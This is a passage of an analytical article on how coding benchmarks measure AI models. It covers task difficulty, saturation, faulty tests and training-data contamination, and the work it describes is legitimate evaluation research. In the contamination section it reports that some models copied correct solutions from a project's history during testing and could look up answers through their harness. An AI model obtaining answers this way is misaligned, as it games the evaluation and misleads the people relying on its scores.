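Results from the Technical University of Darmstadt make it possible to count such tasks. In November 2025, Sharifloo and colleagues reported giving six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks: all of HumanEval, and the selections from MBPP, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench described earlier. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-Coder, Mistral 3.2 24B and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have overtaken all six, so their ranking matters less now than how the tasks separated them.

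| Benchmark | Tasks | All six pass | Results differ | All six fail | Tasks separating an average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 113 | 50 | 1 | 22 |
| MBPP | 378 | 318 | 58 | 2 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 43 | 97 | 35 | 45 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 14 | 58 | 76 | 27 |

The last column follows from the study's counts. Six models form 15 pairs, and a task that k of the models fail separates k × (6 − k) of those pairs. MBPP has more than twice as many tasks as HumanEval but separates an average pair no better. On 45 of its 58 useful tasks, only one model failed, usually Llama or Mistral. Those tasks show which models are weakest but barely help compare the other four, which each failed 9 to 14 tasks.

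Deleting the tasks on which results didn't differ would widen the gaps between scores without making the comparison more reliable. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 162 tasks and Llama passed 132, a gap of 18 points. On the 50 tasks where results differed, they scored 98% and 38%, a gap of 60 points. The net difference is still 30 tasks, and the margin of error has grown along with the gap. To learn more, an evaluator has to replace the deleted tasks with ones that some models pass and others fail.

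Tasks that some models pass and others fail do not always produce a wide gap in scores. BigCodeBench-Hard has more of these tasks than HumanEval, yet its best and worst models are only 13 tasks apart, compared with 30 on HumanEval. Different models passed different tasks, so the differences partly cancelled out in the totals, and Llama, which was last on HumanEval, came first here. Some of this may be luck, since a model that passes a task half the time could pass or fail it in a single attempt.

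### What makes a task hard

Sharifloo and colleagues also tested whether models fail tasks because the solutions are complicated. They measured the reference solutions in six ways, including length, the number of function calls, and cyclomatic complexity, which reflects how many branches and loops a program has. They checked how well each measure predicted the share of models that failed a task.

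On LiveCodeBench, a straight-line fit to the best measures explained up to 32% of the variation in failure rates (an R² of 0.32). On HumanEval and MBPP, the measures explained almost nothing, perhaps partly because most tasks had no failures, which left little variation to explain. On BigCodeBench-Hard, length and nesting depth reached an R² of about 0.14 to 0.15, which the study treats as statistically insignificant. But an R² of that size would be highly significant if the regression included all 148 tasks. The reported p-values of 0.07 to 0.09 would fit about 20 data points, which is too few to rule out a real link.

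A simpler comparison supports the idea that "hard" means different things on different benchmarks. Reference solutions average 30 lines on LiveCodeBench and 16 on BigCodeBench-Hard, but all six models failed 20% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 51% of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. The difficulty of BigCodeBench-Hard therefore doesn't come mainly from the length of the code.

To look for other causes, the researchers read the models' answers to the 114 tasks that none of them solved. They found four patterns: models mistook the problem for a more familiar one, used a flawed or incomplete algorithm, mishandled unusual inputs, or returned the result in the wrong format.

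The one HumanEval task that none of the six models solved asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid subsequence with at least one pair nested inside another. All six mistook it for the standard exercise of matching opening and closing brackets, and their code returned "true" as soon as it detected nesting. Given `[[]`, such code would return "true" when the inner pair closes, even though the outer bracket never does.

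The mix of failure patterns differed between benchmarks. Unusual inputs and wrong formats made up 11 of the 62 instances on LiveCodeBench but 59 of the 118 on BigCodeBench-Hard, where many failures came from vague instructions combined with strict tests. A model that became much better at designing algorithms could therefore gain much more on LiveCodeBench than on BigCodeBench-Hard.

The sources of difficulty also vary among repository-level and command-line benchmarks. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for predicting which tasks coding agents would solve. Each method's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would score 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, a method that used only the problem statement scored 78.6%, and adding the codebase, the tests and the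 reference solution raised this to 84.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same additions raised the score only from 78.9% to 79.9%, so nearly all the predictable difficulty was already visible in the instructions.

### Putting ability and difficulty on one scale

Counting how many models fail a task is a crude way to measure its difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that the capability of those models also matters. A task that only weak models fail is easier than one that the same number of strong models fail.

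Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates both quantities together. In its simplest form, each model has an ability a, each task has a difficulty b, and the chance that the model passes the task is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When a model's ability a equals a task's difficulty b, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of passes and failures. Only the differences between these values have meaning, so the zero point is arbitrary.

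The formula also shows how much each task contributes to an estimate of a model's ability. If p is the chance of passing, a tiny increase in ability raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in a result as the square of the rate at which p rises with ability, divided by the variance, which here is p(1 − p) again. Information is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half, which happens when a equals b. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01, so one well-matched task gives about as much information as 25 tasks that the model passes 99% of the time.

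The table below applies the formula to two models with abilities 0 and 1, on benchmarks that each contain tasks of a single difficulty. The last column gives the number of tasks at which the expected gap equals its 95% margin of error.

| Task difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (very easy) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | about 730 |
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 95% | 7 | about 110 |
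| 0.5 (well matched) | 38% | 62% | 24 | about 30 |
| 3 (hard) | 5% | 12% | 7 | about 110 |
| 5 (very hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 | about 730 |

The difference in ability between the two models is the same in every row. Someone who saw only the first row would think they were practically tied, and HumanEval's 164 tasks would be far too few to reveal the difference. A benchmark that is much too hard is just as uninformative, although its tasks may become useful as models improve.

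Two Anthropic models showed a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 (83.8% to 78.9%) and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0 (33.8% to 21.1%). If every task in a version were equally difficult, the formula would put the two models 0.32 units apart on version 2.1 and 0.65 on version 3.0. Because this distance also grew, greater difficulty may not explain the whole change. Version 3.0 also covers more kinds of work, and it has only 74 tasks, so sampling error could explain the remaining difference.

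Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and Sun and colleagues studied how evenly 25 of them cover the range of difficulty. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of many models and rescaled the estimates from 0 to 1. HumanEval has a gap of 0.165 where there are no tasks, and its five widest gaps add up to 0.42. MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, has narrower gaps, but its tasks are distributed less evenly.

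Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no tasks, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, however many times the evaluator runs it. The proof allows for a model that gets better at tasks of one difficulty and no others. The formula they used to estimate the difficulties rules this out, because under it a rise in ability improves a model's chances on every task. So these gaps matter only to the extent that real models depart from the formula.

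*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) rates each task by its discrimination as well as its difficulty. Discrimination is how steeply the chance of passing rises with a model's ability. When it is low, even some strong models fail the task, so a pass or failure is weak evidence of a model's ability, even if the task's difficulty matches that ability well. Tasks with vague instructions and strict tests, like those in BigCodeBench-Hard, probably have low discrimination.

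Evaluators can also use difficulty estimates to save money. Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500. They tested a procedure that first predicts a model's ability from other models' results, then repeatedly picks the task that the model's estimated chance of solving is closest to 50%. For 30 combinations of model and harness, the starting prediction alone was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The procedure's advantage over random selection had disappeared by about 40 tasks, so careful selection mainly helps people who can afford to run very few tasks.

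### Saturation

A benchmark well matched to current models becomes easy as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest attainable, and stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still well below that maximum. The maximum may be lower than 100%, because faulty tasks can reject good answers.

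Scores on HumanEval rose from 28.8% for Codex in 2021 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 in the Darmstadt study, leaving two tasks unsolved. Scores on LiveCodeBench approached the maximum in less time. On the leaderboard of Vals AI, a company that tests models, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 43.4% and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 86.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5% on 1 September 2026. The best of these scores rose by 43 points in a year and by only 4 in the following ten months.

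Thirty-six models on that leaderboard score between 85% and 90.5%. Among them, GPT-5 Mini scores 86.6% and the larger GPT-5 scores 85.9%, a difference of about seven problems in a thousand. Vals AI has stopped running LiveCodeBench on new models. The benchmark is saturated for models near the top, but it could still separate weaker ones, such as GPT-4o Mini, which scores 26.4%, and GPT-4.1, which scores 54.7%.

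Terminal-Bench's developers have changed its tasks in response to rising scores. The first version appeared in May 2025, when Terminal-Bench (2025) reported a leading score of 43.2%. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, on which every model then scored below 65%. The later figures in the table come from the project's own pages, Snorkel AI and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

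| Version | Date of score | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 43.2% | Claude Opus 4 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 83.4% | GPT-5.5 |
| 2.1 | September 2026 | 87.4% | GPT-6 Astra |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.0 | late 2026 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Version 2.1 is now close to saturation. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. By October, Vals AI had archived this benchmark too, with its top three models less than two points apart.

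The rise from 34.4% on version 3.0 to 67.2% on version 4.0 overstates how much models improved. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team repaired or removed faulty tasks and gave models eight hours for every task, after some had run out of time on version 3.0. Much of the rise probably still reflects better models, since removing two tasks that every model solved would have lowered the scores slightly.

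The top score on version 4.0 is 67%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the benchmark does not separate the leaders. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1%. The gap between first and third is about two of the 66 tasks, while the margin of error for a single score, by the formula given earlier, is about 11 points either way. At least for these three models, the benchmark is stagnated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense. It has too few tasks, and harder tasks alone would not fix this because the current ones are already close to the models' level.

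How common saturation is depends on the measure. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get R, then compute an index, e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks with its square root, so that 1,000 tasks count as about 32. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard, where the best and fifth-best models are 1.9 points apart, this makes the index 0.94, or "very high", while using all 1,000 problems makes it 0.15, or "low". When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of tasks, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though the order of the benchmarks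 changed little.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index falls as the number of tasks rises.

Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be good news, since models may have mastered the tasks in a benchmark. If several models score almost perfectly on HumanEval and didn't learn the answers in training, someone who needs only short Python functions could choose the cheapest of them.

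## When the tests grade wrongly

Automated tests make two kinds of mistakes. They can fail code that does what the task asked, usually because they check for a detail or feature that wasn't in the task. They can also pass code that is wrong, because they check too little. The first kind lowers a benchmark score and the second raises it, so the total can look plausible even if many of the individual grades are wrong.

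### Correct code that fails

Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, and the tests can depend on details of those fixes. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified gives the example of pylint-dev__pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to say what type a value should have. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

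Pylint's developers solved this partly with a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. The issue never mentions that name. If a model solves the problem with a function called anything else, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The model then fails the task, even if its diagrams are exactly what the user wanted.

In sympy__sympy-18199, the tests cover work that the task description leaves out. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task is to fix a bug where the function omits the solution x = 0 when p divides a exactly, as with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for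 the other two.

SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements and function names should prevent failures like the one in Pylint, but a list can be wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that a model would fail by following the instructions, because they specified one space and the hidden test required two.

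Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's code. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it noted that the computing environments for SWE-bench tasks were sometimes hard to set up reliably, which made tests fail regardless of what the model had written.

### Wrong code that passes

Researchers first tackled lenient tests in function-level benchmarks. In 2023, the EvalPlus project produced HumanEval+ and MBPP+ by adding about 80 times as many tests, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

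SWE-bench has the same weakness. In the study behind SWE-bench+, a stricter version of the benchmark, Aleithan and colleagues manually checked 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent. Of these, 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). The same paper cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

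Running more of a project's own tests would catch some but not all of these patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches could pass every test the developers had written and still be wrong. It traced 36.4% of the certainly incorrect patches to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for SWE-bench Verified. It first wrote tests for the code that the human fix affects. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the original tests, and added tests to catch the ones its first tests missed. Yu and colleagues ran all the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 systems on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%, and the systems' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points.

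A manual review of 100 of the rejected patches found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35, which handled the main case but missed others. The omission can be small. For example, the task django__django-10973 is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, because the new method accepts only text. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They fail the new test, which tries passwords of other types, such as whole numbers.

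The patches do mishandle such passwords. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a strict auditor could object to the new test much as OpenAI objected to SymPy's. Whether a test is too lenient or too strict depends on what a competent programmer should have inferred from the issue, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

Yu and colleagues checked their own tests for this problem and corrected the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because they were tied too closely to the human fix. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total. That is still about twice the 7.8% in the earlier study. A fair estimate for leading systems in 2025 is therefore that between one in thirteen and one in five passing patches were wrong.

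### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's first audit looked mainly for tests that were too strict. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on SWE-bench Verified and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests enforced details of the human fix, as in a Pylint task. In another 26, they checked for features missing from the description, as in a SymPy task, and the remaining seven had other problems.

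The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and broken tasks are bound to be common among those. The 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of all 500. o3 reliably solved the 362 tasks left out of the audit, so their tests can't reject every solution. Those tests could easily be too lenient, though, and an audit of failures would not find that. The 82 broken tasks had all passed the 2024 review, which was meant to remove unfair tests.

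In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the codebase and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
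- Five engineers reviewed each task, starting from the description, the tests and the human fix. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

The faults included strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and lenient tests. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the number of broken tasks may be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another benchmark.

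OpenAI has an interest in these findings because it sells models that compete on both benchmarks. R&D World (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, well behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3%, so OpenAI benefits if people stop trusting that benchmark. But OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months earlier, and retracting that advice was embarrassing.

Outside checks also support the main finding. A programmer who audited all of SWE-Bench Pro reported in an online discussion that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that required exact names. Tasks with lenient tests are solvable, so a fair comparison should exclude them from OpenAI's totals. That leaves about 170 tasks (23%) in the agents' review and 180 (25%) in the engineers' review, close to the top of the programmer's range. The programmer's figure comes from a short comment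 and deserves less weight than a full study, but the agreement makes it hard to argue that OpenAI invented the problem.

Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked individual grades on SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat (2026), it drew 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches actually solved the problem. According to that judge, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. The exact rates are uncertain because 30 tasks is a small sample and Datacurve has as much of a stake in the result as OpenAI.

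Outside evidence is less favourable to OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%, or 25 to 50 tasks, and called it relatively low. OpenAI's 82 may include tasks that Epoch AI would have considered hard but fair.

### Scores above the ceiling

If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be the share of sound tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 82 broken tasks and 418 sound ones, so the limit would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so models seemed to have almost no room left to improve.

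Some models score well above what they could if they failed every flawed task. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, so the model failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI had found to be flawed, the model must have passed the other 67. For SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation uses Claude Mythos 5's score of 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks passed.

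| | Verified | Pro, agents' review | Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of sound tasks | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score | 97.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 67 | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with lenient tests | not counted | 30 | 69 |
| Passes left to explain, at least | 67 | 26 | 36 |

The last row for SWE-Bench Pro assumes the model passed every task with lenient tests, since these are easy to pass. That still leaves at least 26 or 36 passes on tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The true numbers are probably higher, because the calculation also assumes the model passed every sound task.

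Some of these passes could be good guesses. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but accepts any that happen to match the human fix, and a model that has studied a project's conventions may choose the same function name as its developers. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of the passes, because OpenAI had its agents read the surrounding code so that they would not mark a task as broken when a careful reader could work out the missing detail.

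The reviewers may also have been wrong about some tasks. The agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of cases. Reviewer error could explain all 36 unexplained passes in the engineers' review if the engineers misjudged about a fifth of the 180 tasks they considered broken for reasons other than lenient tests. The same calculation for the agents' review gives about 15%. These error rates are high but plausible, and the rates needed would be lower if some of the passes were good guesses.

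Another possibility is that models knew the answer or found it. OpenAI first suspected its models had seen the answers when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history. Neither observation shows how Claude Mythos 5 reached 80.3%.

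On SWE-Bench Pro, guesses and misjudged tasks might be enough to explain the excess. They are a less convincing explanation for SWE-bench Verified, where one model passed at least 67 of 82 tasks that experienced engineers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Seven models from five companies scored 95% or more on Vals AI's leaderboard, so each passed at least 57 of the 82. Either the engineers were wrong about most of these tasks, or the models had information that the task descriptions don't contain. The scores alone don't show which is true, but in either case 83.6% was not a real upper limit.

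### How wrong grades change a ranking

It is tempting to think that bad tests do little harm to comparisons, because every model faces the same ones. This is true under one condition, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a model solves a share q of the tasks correctly. The tests reject a share s of its correct solutions and accept a share l of its wrong ones. Its score is then

score = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)l

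If s and l are the same for models A and B, the gap between their scores is

score of A − score of B = (q of A − q of B) × (1 − s − l)

The last factor is positive as long as the tests accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so the better model stays ahead on average, but the measured gap shrinks. With Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro, s = 0.24 and l = 0.085, the factor is 0.675, and a true difference of 10 points is measured as less than 7. An evaluator would need more than twice as many tasks to detect it with the same confidence.

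Grading errors can reverse the ranking of two models when the error rates differ between them. If model A solves 80% of the tasks correctly and model B solves 76%, applying Datacurve's error rates to both gives A a score of 62.5% and B a score of 59.8%. If the tests reject only 18% of B's correct solutions instead of 24%, perhaps because B more often chooses the same names as the developers, B's score rises to 64.4%, almost two points above A's, even though B solves fewer tasks.

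The rates probably differ between models. A model that has memorized a project's code will pass strict tests that fail an equally good solution written independently. Lenient tests favour models that fix only the reported case, because they don't check the others.

The second effect appears in Yu and colleagues' results for real systems. The top five on the original leaderboard scored between 76.4% and 78.8%, a range of 2.4 points. Under the new tests they lost between 12.0 and 16.6 points, a wider range than the one that had separated them. The leader, TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, lost 12 points and moved into first place with 65.4%.

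Sampling error alone could have reordered those five systems, so their original ranking meant little even before anyone questioned the tests. The change across all 30 systems is more informative. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change, and it was 0.86 when Yu and colleagues excluded the 53 tasks whose new tests had been too strict. The order therefore stayed broadly the same, although every system changed rank.

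Smaller corrections have also changed rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and repaired the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong patches that had been graded as correct on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark. Correcting these grades changed 11 of 45 places on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. The top two systems on Verified had been 0.8 percentage points apart, or four tasks, so a few wrong grades could decide which one ranked first.

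Replacing a faulty benchmark can also change a ranking. When Artificial Analysis substituted DeepSWE for SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness, which had 73. DeepSWE has different tasks as well as different tests, so we can't tell from the index how much of GPT-5.5's gain came from fairer grading.

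## When models have seen the answers

Models may pass some unfair tasks from memory. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task, django__django-14725, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while solving the task, wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". GPT-5.2 had apparently learned about the change from Django's release notes.

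Contamination happens when a benchmark's answers get into a model's training data. SWE-bench's answers can get there in many ways. Companies train models on public code, and later versions of Django contain the fixes to its old bugs. The pull requests show those fixes line by line. Copies of the benchmark on the web put the issue, the fix and the hidden tests together. OpenAI's article about contamination also prints the reference solutions to three tasks.

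A model can also look up an answer during the test if its harness gives it access to the web or to the project's later history. Evaluators can block this access, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

### How much memory adds to a score

Let q be the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model has memorised, a its pass rate on unseen tasks, and m its pass rate on memorised ones. Then

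score = (1 − q)a + qm

Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's tasks. If it passes 95% of those and 60% of the tasks it hasn't seen, it scores 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60, or 67%. A model that has memorised none of the benchmark and scores 64% is better at new tasks, but its score is three points lower.

Memory adds q(m − a) to the score, which is 7 points here. With the same q and m, a model that passes 30% of unseen tasks would gain 13 points, and one that passes 80% would gain 3. If q and m are the same for all models, the gaps between their scores are multiplied by 1 − q, but the models stay in the same order. Contamination can reverse rankings when some models were trained on more of the benchmark than others. Such differences are likely, because companies train on different data, and a benchmark from 2023 has had more time to get into the training data of a model from 2026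 than of one from 2024.

The formula assumes that a model has memorised each task either fully or not at all, and that memorised tasks are about as hard as the rest. It is still useful for estimating how much a given amount of contamination would change a score. Finding q and m is hard because the makers of leading models rarely disclose their training data.

### Searching the training data

Researchers who have access to the training data can search it for the benchmark tasks. Riddell, Ni and Cohan did this in 2024 for HumanEval and MBPP. According to Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, they found that models' performance differed by 32 to 62.5% between the tasks most similar to the training data and those least similar.

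Memorised answers may not explain all of that gap. Tasks that resemble a lot of existing code tend to be standard exercises, which would probably be easier for a model even if it had never seen the exact task. The search can also miss contamination because, as Jain and colleagues point out, both exact and approximate text matching can fail to detect a rephrased copy of a task.

### Comparing scores before and after a date

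LiveCodeBench dates its problems, so an evaluator can look for contamination without seeing a model's training data. The evaluator compares the model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Jain and colleagues found that a 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek passed about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores dropped on LeetCode problems published after its official cutoff in November 2023. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

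Harder problems in later months probably don't explain the drops, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop on the same problems. The drops were also mostly confined to LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable. This suggests that DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o had trained on LeetCode problems. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so a monthly score of 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. DeepSeek's drop is much too large to be noise, but Codestral's 8-point drop is weaker evidence.

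SWE-bench's tasks are all older than today's models, so evaluators need newer tasks for comparison. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) collected such tasks automatically from GitHub. It ran every model in the same simple harness and compared each model's score on SWE-bench Verified with its score on tasks from March and April 2025.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks | Drop in ability units |
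|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 0.22 |

The last column uses the item response theory formula given earlier, in which a model's chance of passing depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. If the new tasks were harder by a fixed amount, every model should drop by about the same number of units. If more of the new tasks were unsolvable, every model should lose the same proportion of its score, but the March DeepSeek model lost 46% and Qwen lost 18%.

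These differences suggest that something inflated DeepSeek's scores on SWE-bench Verified. The March version beat the December version by 4.5 points there but was no better on the new tasks. The cause could be contamination, or training aimed at tasks of that kind. Luck could also explain part of the difference, because there were only about a hundred new tasks, so a score of 21% has a standard error of 4 points.

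### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI tried to get models to repeat the answers to tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written reference solution and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model judged how much new information each reply contained. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement.

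OpenAI's published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the answer. One task, django__django-11099, is about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID and returned the developers' fix, with the correct file and line numbers. The pattern in that fix begins with `^` and ends with `\Z`, although the user who reported the bug had suggested `\A` for the beginning. Gemini could have learned the pattern from any later copy of Django, but the line numbers suggest that it had seen the patch itself.

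Given a task ID and part of the description, GPT-5.2 recalled that the fix to Django's login code added the condition `if username is None or password is None`. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's answer the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. Its patch would therefore reject a login whenever a website passes the user's name under another field, such as `email`.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The human fix deleted those lines, so they come from the old file, which a model can read during the test. The quotation is therefore better evidence that Claude knew Astropy's code than that it knew the fix.

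These examples show that q is above zero for some models, but OpenAI gives no count of the tasks each model remembered. A model may also have memorised a task without revealing it in 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, which would have made a model seem to remember a task it had not memorised, though OpenAI used another judge to check its strong examples for this. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

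To judge whether a model has memorized unusually much, researchers need to know how well it could do by guessing. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only a project's name and an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% on issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. In another test, they deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the human version on SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

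The other projects are also famous and have been public for years, so general familiarity with open-source code does not easily explain the 23-point gap. Differences between the projects could still account for some of it. For example, one scikit-learn issue about `RidgeClassifierCV` contains the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which reveals the folder. Liang and colleagues also report accuracy excluding issues with such clues, but file names may still be easier to guess in some projects than in others.

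*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating q. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece and looked for correct details that the model had not yet been told. Every model they tested produced at least one such detail, for example the name of the affected file, on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

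The formula shows that 65% is too high a value for q. If GPT-5.1 had memorised 65% of the tasks and passed 95% of those, it would have scored at least 62%, but it scored 44.6%. Evidently, a model can often know which file to edit without knowing the fix. If q were 18% and m still 95%, GPT-5.1's pass rate on unseen tasks would be 34%, and memory would account for about 11 points of its score. This is still a rough estimate, because the experts' test had no comparison with new issues, and a model that knows Django well could work out some of the details.

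### Changing the tasks

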